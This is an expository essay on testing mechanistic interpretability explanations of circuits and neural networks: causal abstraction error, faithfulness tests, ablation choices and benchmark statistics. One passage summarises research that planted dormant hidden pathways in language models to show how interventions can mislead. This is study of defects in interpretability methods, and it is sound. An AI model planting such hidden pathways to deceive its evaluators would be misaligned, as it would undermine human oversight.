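All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic. The software by Méloux and colleagues can take a probabilistic model and compare probabilities, but their reported results don't use this option, and they leave run-by-run matching of noise to future work. Their noise tests therefore show whether a measure changes when a deterministic explanation stops fitting, but they can't show whether it would accept a correct probabilistic explanation or reject one with the wrong error rate.

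The predator-prey example is a harder case. In one broken version, the number of births at each step is random, but its expected value is unchanged. The equations still correctly give the expected births for a given population, so someone who meant them only as a description of averages could reasonably dispute the label "invalid".

A researcher can distinguish noise from a wrong rule by repeating each run. Averaging the half-adder's sum voltage over 100 runs would reduce the noise from 1.5 V to 0.15 V, and the average would fall in the right window 99.9% of the time. The XOR model's error would almost disappear. The model with OR in place of XOR would still predict a sum of 1 when both inputs are 1, but the average voltage would be close to 0. The probabilistic full adder's answer likewise comes from the share of time it spends in each state rather than its state at one moment.

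### Noise near a boundary

The gene network's value map has no gap, so noise there does flip bits. The target gene counts as "on" if its level is above 0.5 in either of the two cells next to the signalling cell, and the noise on those levels has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the noise in each cell is independent, a gene at 0 in both cells will read as "on" about 20% of the time, while a gene at 1 in both will read as "off" only about 1% of the time. The noise is symmetrical, but false "on" readings are more common because they require only one cell to be wrong, while false "off" readings here require both.

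In the noise experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that bottom-up sampling, which chooses low-level states directly, gave valid abstractions higher errors than top-down sampling did. They explain that bottom-up sampling produced interventions near the boundaries of the value map, where noise is more likely to change the reading, while top-down sampling stayed well inside them. For example, noise of this size would push a gene level of 0.6 below the threshold 40% of the time, but a level of 1 only 11% of the time. Top-down sampling reliably detected the noisy version after 25 to 30 interventions, and bottom-up sampling needed more.

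Whether a test should include states near a boundary depends on its purpose. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern note that people often use an abstraction precisely to ignore rare boundary cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average. The paper therefore weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the way someone carries out the high-level one. This suits a person who wants to use the explanation, but checking whether 0.5 is the right place for the threshold requires testing levels close to it.

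## Faithfulness: testing what an explanation leaves out

Anyone who explains a system by naming some of its parts is also claiming that the other parts make no difference. Researchers discuss this claim using the term "faithfulness", which they use in at least three ways.

Broadly, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a system works, whether or not people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is. They imagine a language model that explains its answers by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these explanations than without them, because the highlighted punctuation would look odd and make them suspicious of the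 wrong answers. Yet the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' opinions nor their performance can measure faithfulness. They also argue that people can't judge it directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Adders are useful for testing because we already know how they work and can check an explanation against that knowledge. For real models, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

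In research on neural networks, the word usually applies to a circuit, meaning a set of parts that supposedly performs some task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define faithfulness as the degree to which a circuit captures the full model's performance. Researchers measure it by disabling everything outside the circuit, which they call ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula:

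faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything disabled) / (full network − everything disabled)

If the full network scores 10 on a task, the circuit alone scores 8 and a fully disabled network scores 2, the circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. The same formula gives the circuit's "completeness" when the researcher disables the circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and it has a completeness of 0 because nothing outside it can do the task.

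Méloux and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the parts it leaves out have no effect on what it describes. This is a stricter requirement than circuit faithfulness. Suppose a chip contains two identical adders, P and Q, and OR gates combine their outputs. If a researcher holds Q's wires at 0, P still gets every sum right, so P is perfectly faithful by the circuit faithfulness formula. But random values on Q's output wires would send incorrect 1s through the OR gates and make many of the chip's answers wrong, so an explanation that mentions only P leaves out a part that affects the output.

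### Overwriting the unmapped parts

To test for this, Méloux and colleagues add a step to the sampling procedure for the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the top-down version, the whole procedure is:

1. Choose some high-level variables and a value for each.
2. Set the matching low-level parts to states that stand for those values.
3. Overwrite every unmapped variable with a random value.
4. Run the low-level model and translate the result.
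5. Run the high-level model with only the settings from step 1, and count any difference as error.

Step 3 replaces a Boolean variable with a random bit, shifts an integer by −1, 0 or 1, or applies Gaussian noise to a continuous variable. This step has no counterpart in the high-level model, so it changes nothing if the explanation is right. The researcher decides how often to include it. Two of the six small systems that Méloux and colleagues built have mistakes that only this step can reveal.

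One of them is a predator-prey model. The explanation is that the final populations depend only on the initial ones. In the faulty version, an unmapped resource r also multiplies the final prey population by 1 + γr, where the constant γ sets the strength of the effect. The resource stays at 0 unless someone disturbs it, so the factor is normally 1, and changing only the initial populations will never expose the fault. If γ were 0.5 and the explanation predicted 100 prey, setting r to 1 would give 150 and setting it to −1 would give 50. The average would still be 100, so a researcher who compared only average populations would miss the mistake. CAE adds up the disagreement from each run, so the two errors don't cancel. The faulty version's error was close to 0 without step 3 and close to 1 with it.

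In the other system, the explanation is that x determines m and m determines y, while two further bits, a and b, do nothing. This is true of the correct version, where y simply equals m. The faulty version has a hidden backup path:

y = m OR (a XOR b)

| a | b | y when m is 0 | y when m is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The path has no effect when a and b are equal or when m is already 1. Random bits differ half the time, so if m is 0 half the time, the mistake shows in a quarter of runs, and 11 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that every run includes step 3 and that none sets y directly. Méloux and colleagues found that CAE detected the path more reliably as they took more samples, while the version without step 3 consistently failed.

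The XOR path is easy to trigger. A path that required ten unmapped bits to all be 1 would show up in only one run in 2,048, so having the same 95% chance of finding it would take about 6,100 runs.

Language models contain backup paths too. The circuit in GPT-2 that completes the sentence about John's apple with "Mary" relies on three attention heads, which are units within the attention layers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three only lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. While the three main heads are working, the backups seem to have almost no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that scores calculated for one part at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They measured how much each head's effect grew once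 the main heads were removed. This ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

The backup heads resemble the path through a and b, which matters only when m is 0. A researcher who overwrote a and b but always left m at 1 would find no effect. Both cases are reasons to intervene on the named parts and the left-out parts in the same run, as the procedure above does.

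### Which parts are exempt

The test can't cover every part that an explanation doesn't mention. If step 3 gave random bits to the two-bit adder's six internal gate wires, both sum digits would become random, and the correct explanation would get Sum wrong in three quarters of ordinary additions. Méloux and colleagues therefore exempt internal variables from the test.

Each gate wire depends only on variables that the explanation mentions. For example, A and B determine the value of the wire that carries a₀ XOR b₀. Forcing that wire to a different value breaks the mechanism that carries out the high-level rule, which is little evidence against the rule.

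But whoever writes the explanation also decides which parts are internal, and the test doesn't check that decision. Someone defending the faulty account of the backup path could declare a and b internal to the rule that turns m into y. Step 3 would then have nothing to overwrite, and the error would fall to zero, even though neither the system nor the explanation's rules had changed.

A stricter policy would exempt a part only if the system computes it entirely from the inputs of the rule it belongs to. All six gate wires would qualify, but the bits a and b would not, because their values come from outside and not from m. This policy would be hard to apply to a transformer, because almost every component reads from the residual stream, which mixes information from many sources. Very few parts might qualify.

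The half-adder's power supply is hard to classify under any policy. Its voltage doesn't depend on a or b, so it isn't part of the XOR rule's machinery in the way a gate wire is. It isn't inert either, because the gates would stop working at a random supply voltage. Yet nobody would call the XOR account wrong for not mentioning that the chip has to be switched on. Méloux and colleagues exempt the power supply, which seems right because it is a background condition, but their scheme has no category for those.

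These exemptions leave very few nodes to test in the ten benchmark systems. In the transistor half-adder, every node is either mapped or internal, so there is nothing to test and CAE is the same measure with or without the test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of most of their systems and warn readers not to treat the two sets of scores as independent evidence.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the two-bit adder. Its appendix on valid abstractions lists the adder as one of only two benchmark systems with unmapped variables. But according to its description of the circuit, every wire is either mapped or internal, which leaves no unmapped variables. The description is probably right, because the nine mapped wires and six internal ones account for all fifteen wires in the usual design.

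In the gene network, the other system they name, the parts that the correct map leaves out appear to be the target gene's levels in two cells farther from the signal. A single update produces both these levels and those in the two mapped cells, so overwriting the unmapped levels could hardly affect the mapped ones.

The case for faithfulness testing therefore rests mainly on the resource and the backup path, two small systems that Méloux and colleagues designed to need it. These systems show that a measure without the test can miss a kind of mistake, but not how often explanations of realistic systems contain it.

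### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Most circuit researchers replace each left-out signal with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (called resampling), rather than with a random value. The half-adder's wire n1, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, shows how much these replacements can differ.

- Replacing n1 with zero makes the circuit output a carry of 1 and a sum of 0 for every input, as if both inputs were always 1.
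- Its average voltage over the four input pairs is 3.75 V, which the benchmark's map reads as neither 0 nor 1.
- Resampling gives 5 V three times out of four and 0 V otherwise, so n1 always has a voltage that it could have in normal use.

So a zero on this wire doesn't switch anything off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about networks, where there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

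If a and b normally have the same fixed value, none of these replacements would reveal the backup path, because a and b stay equal whether they are set to zero, to their averages, or to values taken from ordinary runs. Only changing a and b independently can reveal it.

The choice of replacement can also change a circuit's score greatly. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure. They then retested the "Mary" circuit, whose discoverers had found that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Some reasonable variations on the procedure gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%.

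Even in a compiled network, which connections belong in the answer key can depend on what replaces a removed signal. In the Tracr network that calculates what fraction of tokens are x, one connection runs from the input to an attention layer, which uses it only for the tokens' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its signal is resampled from another input, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros. Earlier researchers had run three circuit-finding methods with resampling but scored them against a key that assumed zeros, and none of the methods recovered the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the key that matched resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

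Both keys are correct. One shows which connections the network needs at all, and the other shows which carry something that varies from input to input. Random overwriting would destroy the position information just as zeros do, so it belongs with the stricter key.

Geng and colleagues found that no replacement is safest for every task. Besides the InterpBench networks, they tested circuits that people had found in ordinary language models. For one that completes a range of years with a later year, the faithfulness score ranked the worse of two altered versions higher in 4.4% of comparisons with resampling and 53.4% with zeros. When they compared the published "Mary" circuit with altered versions, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of comparisons with averages and 3.9% with zeros. They judged behaviour itself by resampling, which may somewhat favour that method. Zeros and averages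 had no such advantage, and neither was consistently better.

A circuit that does well under one replacement can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resampling to evaluate circuits for completing Python documentation in three language models. With averages instead, the circuits in two of the models scored 0.00, while the third still scored 0.92.

### States that a system never enters

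Random values can put a system into a state it would never reach by itself, which can make a correct explanation look worse. This happened in the small system where m can hold any value from 0 to 3 but ordinary inputs produce only 0 or 2. Méloux and colleagues report that overwriting unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into the same region as the unreached states. This raised the correct explanation's error, bringing it closer to the wrong explanation's error, so CAE needed more samples to distinguish the two than it did without the faithfulness test. Their written description of this system mentions no unmapped variables, so it isn't clear which parts the test overwrote.

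Unnatural states can also make a wrong explanation look right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push a network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. In some of its artificial examples, these states activate a hidden pathway that happens to give the answer the researcher predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt, and they could switch it off to see exactly which interventions had depended on it. They then used distributed alignment search to choose what to swap. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", each of the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps. A researcher who didn't know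 about the pathways would have taken these successes as evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

In the pronoun task, two common measures of how far a swap takes the network from its usual states did worse than guessing at identifying misleading swaps, because these tended to stay closer to the usual states than genuine swaps did. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that limits later neurons to their normal ranges and checks whether the effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. The true share of misleading interventions could be higher, because the test is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

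The planted pathways are very similar to the path through a and b, since both stay silent in ordinary use. Méloux and colleagues count an explanation as wrong if it omits the silent path, whereas Liu and Chen don't consider the silent pathway part of the model's natural mechanism and regard an intervention that activates it as misleading.

As with the states that m never reaches, the right view depends on whether the explanation has to hold only in ordinary use or also for unusual inputs and after someone modifies the network. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which of these requirements it tests.

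### Proving that the rest doesn't matter

Sampling can't prove that a left-out part has no effect. The backup path can be checked completely in eight runs, covering two values of x for each of the four combinations of a and b, and two of those runs reveal the mistake. Nobody can try every value of a neural network's signals, but verification software can sometimes prove a limit on a network's output for a whole range of values.

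Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such software to find circuits in image classifiers. They start with a continuous set of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given one. As the input varies over this set, the parts outside the circuit take on a range of values. They try to prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for all of these values.

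To do this, they connect the network to a copy of the circuit. The copy receives the image they want to explain, while the signals from the parts left out of the circuit come from the network running on any image in the set. The software tries to prove that the outputs always stay within the tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

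Hadad and colleagues compared this with searches that test each removal using only zeros or only averages. Across four image datasets, between 33% and 63% of the circuits from those searches stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. All the circuits from the proof-based search did, and they were about the same size. The networks were small, but the proof-based search still took between about 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary methods. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle the most advanced models.

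*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, a proof that the search would return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This protects against results that depend on quirks of the dataset, but a stable circuit can still leave out something important.

The proof by Hadad and colleagues covers only values that the left-out parts can take on inputs in the chosen set. This prevents false alarms from impossible states, but it also means the proof can't reveal a path that is inactive on all those inputs. If a and b were equal for every input in the set, the software could correctly certify the circuit from x through m to y without detecting the backup path.

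## Discrimination: how well a measure separates right from wrong explanations

Discrimination is a measure's ability to give good scores to valid abstractions and bad scores to invalid ones. Several statistics describe it, and a measure can do well on one but badly on another.

Suppose a researcher uses a measure on ten correct explanations and ten broken ones, and rejects any explanation with an error of 0.15 or more. If this rejects eight explanations, and six of those are broken, the first two statistics are:

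- Recall, the share of broken explanations that the researcher rejects: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision, the share of rejected explanations that really are broken: 6 out of 8, or 75%.

Both depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen broken explanation has a higher error than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

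The Mann–Whitney test compares two groups of scores by ranking them all together. It gives the probability of seeing a difference in ranks at least as large as the one observed if both groups came from the same distribution, and researchers usually call the difference significant if this probability is below 5%. Statistical power is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a real difference.

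A significant difference between the scores of correct and broken explanations is weak evidence that a measure is useful. With 100 scores in each group, an AUROC of about 0.58 is enough for significance, so the measure could still put a correct and a broken explanation in the wrong order 42% of the time. Even perfect ranking may not be enough to judge a single explanation. If a measure always gave the correct explanation of some system 0.40 and a broken one 0.41, the difference would be highly significant, but someone with one new explanation that scored 0.40 couldn't tell whether it was correct without knowing what a correct explanation of that system scores. A pass mark that works for every system solves this problem.

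Even when a measure ranks explanations perfectly, a researcher can accept a wrong one by setting the cutoff for rejection too high. Under top-down sampling, the exact Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is 0 for the correct model of the two-bit adder and 12.2% for the shortcut model. With 1,000 interventions per score, the two models' scores would practically never overlap, but a researcher who rejected only models with errors of 15% or more would almost never reject the shortcut model.

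### Four families of measures

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures, which they sorted into observational, functional, information-theoretic and causal families.

Observational measures compare the outputs of the system and the explanation in ordinary use. The simplest is mean squared error. For the two-bit adder, the explanation that replaces every XOR with OR has an error of 2.625 in Sum, while the inverted-carry and shortcut models both have an error of 0.

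Functional measures compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. One of them uses Sobol indices, which give the share of an output's variance that each input explains by itself:

S_a = Var(average sum for each value of a) / Var(sum)

In the half-adder, the sum is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so a's index is 0, and so is b's. If an explanation replaces XOR with OR, the sum is 1 half the time when a is 0 and always when a is 1. Each index is then 1/3, so the indices reveal the mistake. But an explanation in which the sum is 1 exactly when a and b are equal also has indices of 0, even though it is wrong for all four input pairs.

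Information-theoretic measures concern what information the explanation keeps. The information bottleneck score falls as the explanation predicts more about the system's output and rises as it retains more about the input. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

score = (I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) + β H(Y)) / (H(X) + β H(Y))

Here X is the input, T is the explanation's output and Y is the system's output. H is the amount of information in a variable, I is the amount that two variables share, and β is a weight that the researcher chooses. For the half-adder's sum, the input contains two bits of information and the output contains one. The correct explanation therefore scores 1/(2 + β), and the explanation "the sum is always 0" scores β/(2 + β). If β is 1, both score 0.33. A larger β separates them, but the correct explanation scores above 0.10 until β reaches 8.

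Causal measures, such as CAE and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), use interventions, but not all of them test the explanation's rules. Macroscopic invariance, for example, sets a variable to two low-level states with the same meaning, such as 4.7 V and 5.2 V on the half-adder's input a, and checks that the translated output is the same. This is a sensible test of the value map, but it ignores the high-level rules, so an explanation that uses XOR gets the same score as one that uses OR.

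### Pass marks and results

Many of the measures could be applied to only some of the ten systems:

| Measure | Where it could be applied |
| --- | --- |
| Five measures that compare changes over time | Predators and prey only |
| The measure adapted from Symbion | Systems with a finite set of high-level input values |
| Mallows' C_p, which penalises complexity | Systems with a suitable linear stand-in and a known noise level |
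| HSIC, which tests whether errors depend on the explanation's outputs | Systems with at least 20 samples, which excludes the gas (10) and the two-dimensional heat system (5) |
| Structural deviation and the causal sensitivity index | A minority of systems |
| CAE | The widest coverage |

Méloux and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a valid abstraction should score at most 0.10 and an invalid one at least 0.15. The information bottleneck and Sobol measures did badly because they often gave high errors to correct explanations. Some other measures had reasonable precision but low recall: most of the explanations they flagged were broken, but they missed many broken ones. The causal abstraction measures had the highest AUROC.

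The same marks are stricter for some measures than for others, because each measure converts its result to the 0-to-1 scale differently. Relational fidelity, a functional measure, takes the correlation r between the two models' output differences over pairs of inputs and converts it to (1 − r)/2. For the half-adder with OR in place of XOR, r is 0.58 for the sum and 1 for the carry. The average, 0.79, gives a score of 0.11, which is too low to reject an explanation that is wrong for a quarter of inputs. With a conversion of 1 − r, the score would have been 0.21, and the explanation would have been rejected.

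CAE has a similar problem, because the score depends on how interventions are sampled. The two-bit adder explanation with OR for every XOR has an exact CAE of 11.9% if all 3,375 interventions are equally likely. Under top-down sampling with no limit on the number of variables set, its CAE is 24.3%, because that scheme sets Sum directly less often and so hides fewer mistakes. The explanation therefore falls below the 0.15 mark under one scheme and well above it under the other. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the general point that such a score is an average over a distribution of inputs and interventions, so changing the distribution changes the claim. Researchers should therefore report the distribution along with the score.

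The gas simulation shows how CAE responds to mistakes of different sizes. Méloux and colleagues replaced the temperature T in the ideal gas law with T raised to a power α, where the correct value is 1. The error was near 0 at α = 1, about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and about 0.42 at α = 1.5. They describe the error as rising nearly linearly as α falls below 1, which would put it at about 0.07 for α = 0.95. That law is wrong but would pass as valid under the 0.10 threshold. Whether this tolerance is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for.

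Méloux and colleagues also use the gas to argue that CAE can tell a good approximation from a better one. They compared the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of particles and the attraction between them. As they raised the density, the van der Waals equation stayed accurate for longer, as physicists would expect, and both failed at high density. In a thin gas, they write that the van der Waals equation was slightly more faithful in most conditions. Their numbers show the opposite:

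| Quantity predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 0.0231 | 0.0135 |
| Volume | 0.0397 | 0.0520 |
| Temperature | 0.0278 | 0.0435 |

The ideal gas law has the lower error in two of the three cases. Differences this small may be due to chance, since each evaluation uses only ten samples, so the thin-gas results are poor evidence that CAE can rank two good explanations.

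### The six planted errors

The six small systems with planted errors are a harder test, because ordinary outputs reveal none of the errors. For each system, Méloux and colleagues calculated every applicable measure 100 times and used the Mann–Whitney test to see whether the measure distinguished the correct explanation from the wrong one. No observational, functional or information-theoretic measure did so consistently. Only the two versions of CAE with a faithfulness test, top-down and bottom-up, detected all six errors.

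| Planted error | IIA, as reported | IIA, as expected from its definition | CAE without faithfulness test | CAE with faithfulness test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmapped resource | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Unmapped backup path | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate variable | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Spurious mediator | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
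| States never reached | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong causal direction | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The reported IIA results on the last two errors are the reverse of what was expected. This is especially odd because exchanging the system's and the explanation's formulas turns the spurious mediator into the wrong causal direction. IIA should catch both errors if it swaps m and miss both if it doesn't. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines IIA so that a pair of inputs passes only if the outputs match after a swap of each high-level variable, which would include m.

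Somebody may have mixed up the numbers of the last two experiments, though this is only a guess. If the results for "states never reached" and "wrong causal direction" were swapped, all six would match the definition. Random noise on m might occasionally have produced a state that m normally never reaches, which could explain why IIA caught the "states never reached" error, but not why it missed the wrong causal direction.

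If the guess is right, CAE with a faithfulness test would still be the only measure to catch all six errors, but IIA would look better than Méloux and colleagues suggest. IIA would miss an intermediate variable on the wrong scale, a rule for a state that never occurs, and two effects of parts outside the explanation. Someone who cares only about the structure of the named parts in ordinary use could accept these misses.

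### How many interventions it takes

For most systems, statistical power came close to 100% within 30 interventions per score. The gas needed more interventions because its simulation results vary more.

Méloux and colleagues got the figure of 30 interventions by comparing repeated scores for an explanation they knew to be correct with repeated scores for one they knew to be broken. Thirty interventions are not enough to establish that an uncertain explanation is right. If a researcher tested one with 30 random interventions and found no mismatch, they could be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 9.5% of interventions. After 1,000 interventions without a mismatch, the limit would be about 0.3%.

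If an explanation fails on a fraction p of random cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a small p, a 95% chance requires

n ≈ 3/p

so an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many interventions to find.

Méloux and colleagues tested this relationship on transformers compiled with Tracr to rank the numbers in a sequence by size. The wrong explanation is correct except when the first number is the smallest, which it ranks highest instead of lowest. In a random sequence of ℓ different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They tried nine lengths from 2 to 15, with 100 runs for each, and the number of interventions needed for 95% power rose roughly linearly with length. They had predicted about 2.5ℓ interventions. The formula for seeing at least one failure gives 8 interventions for a length of 3 and 44 for a length of 15, so 2.5ℓ is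 slightly too low for the longest sequences.

They conclude that the number of interventions depends on how rare the error is, not on the depth or width of the network. The formula supports this, since it contains only p and n. The experiment is weaker evidence, because longer sequences made both the networks larger and the error rarer. An experiment that enlarged the network while keeping the error equally rare would have separated the two effects. In practice, each intervention also takes longer on a larger network, and nobody knows p in advance.

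Rare errors are easy to construct in a wide adder. Suppose an explanation is correct except that it loses any carry that starts in the ones column and travels through ten further columns. For such a carry to occur, both digits in the ones column must be 1, which has a probability of 1/4. Each of the next ten columns must then contain exactly one 1, which has a probability of 1/2 per column. The explanation therefore fails on

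1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096

of random inputs. A researcher would need about 12,300 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and 30 inputs would give a chance of only 0.7%.

A researcher who suspected that the explanation mishandled long carries could find the mistake with one addition, 2,047 + 1. In binary, 2,047 is eleven 1s, so adding 1 starts a carry that passes through the other ten columns. Méloux and colleagues list as future work this kind of targeted search, in which earlier results guide later interventions.

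Targeted search finds more failures than random sampling would, so the average score is misleading unless the researcher corrects for it. Asiaee describes a correction that weights each result by its probability under the original sampling scheme divided by its probability under the new one. For the wide adder, suppose half the inputs are random and half come from a list of additions with the long carry. About half of all runs then expose the mistake, so five runs give a 97% chance of finding it. Each failure gets a weight of 2/4,097, which brings the expected average back to exactly 1/4,096.

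Asiaee also shows how much data a researcher needs to put a reliable margin of error on a score. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The gap between the pass marks of 0.10 and 0.15 is 0.05 wide. A margin of 0.025 either side of the score, with 95% confidence, takes 2,952 interventions. Other methods need fewer when the results vary little, but this is a long way from 30.

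The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes n beforehand. People often watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. With 1,000 interventions, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a fixed n. Asiaee's simplest method that allows checking after every intervention widens it to 9.5 points. A more complicated method, which accounts for how much the results vary, reduced the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2.

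Even a precise score doesn't show where an explanation is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore look for groups of inputs within which almost all swaps succeed. They trained a GPT-2 model to compute "(p and q) or r" and found an internal state that seemed to hold the answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs, they found that swapping this state worked mainly when "p and q" was false, where the answer is r. This suggested that their explanation needed a separate variable for "p and q".

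The same method would work well on the adder's shortcut model, whose IIA for the internal carry is 50%. It would sort the 32 additions into those with an internal carry and those without, which points to the carry as the variable the model gets wrong.

### How far to trust the comparison

Méloux and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning measure, CAE, and based them on the same definition of validity. They call an explanation valid if it meets the consistency condition, and CAE estimates how far it departs from that condition. With enough suitable interventions, CAE should detect any departure large enough to matter, so its success was largely guaranteed. They could not know in advance whether measures requiring less computation would do as well, or how many interventions CAE would need. They describe the study as a test of practical versions of existing ideas, which fairly describes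 what it can show.

It was also predictable that observational measures would fail on the six planted errors, because none of the errors can be detected from ordinary outputs. The results confirm that such errors are possible but don't show that they are common.

Some rival measures had little chance of scoring well for other reasons. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated Sobol indices from fewer than 100 samples per input on several systems, and that the poor results don't show the measure is uninformative. They present the main comparison as one in which sampling is not a constraint, yet they used 50 samples per run for predators and prey, 10 for the gas and 5 for the two-dimensional heat system. Repeating the runs shows more clearly how much the scores vary, but doesn't make a 5-sample estimate accurate.

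In this benchmark, structural deviation and the causal sensitivity index both measure how much an explanation's CAE changes when its numerical parameters are altered. Structural deviation changes them by 1%, and the causal sensitivity index sets them to zero. Changing an important parameter should make a correct explanation worse, so a high score can mean that the parameter matters rather than that the explanation is wrong. A rule like XOR has no numerical parameters, which may be one reason these measures gave no score on most systems.

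Méloux and colleagues chose the pass marks after seeing the scores, then used them to grade the same scores. This tends to make precision and recall look better than they would on new systems. They could have avoided this by setting the marks on some of the systems and testing them on the rest. The problem doesn't affect CAE's top ranking, because neither AUROC nor the test on the six planted errors uses the marks.

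Méloux and colleagues propose outside contributions and blind evaluations for future versions, which would make the test stronger. In a blind evaluation, outsiders could supply a mix of correct and broken explanations without revealing which were which. This would address the concern about planted errors, particularly if the outsiders also chose how often each kind of error appeared.

Outsiders would still have to agree on what counts as broken. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept is incompletely specified, so each measure has to supply the missing details. Two measures can then disagree because they test for different things. For example, the explanation with the wrong rule for a state that never occurs is broken under one reasonable definition and acceptable under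 another.

No independent replication or direct critique of the benchmark appears to have been published by early December 2026. A replication would not need much computing power, since Méloux and colleagues estimate that the main comparison took about 100 hours on an ordinary laptop. They say they have released the benchmark and their code.

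## When too many explanations pass

Someone could read every wire of the half-adder the other way round, so that a low voltage means 1 and a high voltage means 0. The device would behave exactly as before, but its truth table would change:

| Voltages on a and b | Voltages on sum and carry | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | low, low | 0, 0 gives 0, 0 | 1, 1 gives 1, 1 |
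| low, high | high, low | 0, 1 gives 1, 0 | 1, 0 gives 0, 1 |
| high, low | high, low | 1, 0 gives 1, 0 | 0, 1 gives 0, 1 |
| high, high | low, high | 1, 1 gives 0, 1 | 0, 0 gives 1, 0 |

With the labels swapped, the sum wire is 1 when the inputs are equal, which is XNOR (XOR with its output flipped). The carry wire is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. The outputs, read as a two-digit binary number, now equal a + b + 1, as if a carry were always coming in. The same device therefore has two valid abstractions, each with a Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) of zero under its own map: "the sum is XOR and the carry is AND" and "the sum is XNOR and the carry is OR."

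Swapping every 0 and 1 label in the two-bit adder doesn't change its description. When the circuit adds 3 + 1 with no carry coming in, it gives 4. With the labels swapped, the same voltages mean 0 + 2 with a carry coming in, and the answer is 3. Both readings hold for all 32 inputs, whether or not someone forces the internal carry. Nothing inside the circuit is a reason to prefer either reading, though the way people connect it to keys and displays might be.

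This ambiguity is mild because the two accounts of the half-adder give the same voltages throughout, and relabelling turns one into the other, as it does with the inverted carry. But if people can choose the map more freely, almost anything might pass as an explanation of almost any system.

### What a rock computes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind means running the right program, because if a rock runs every program, that theory implies that the rock has a mind.

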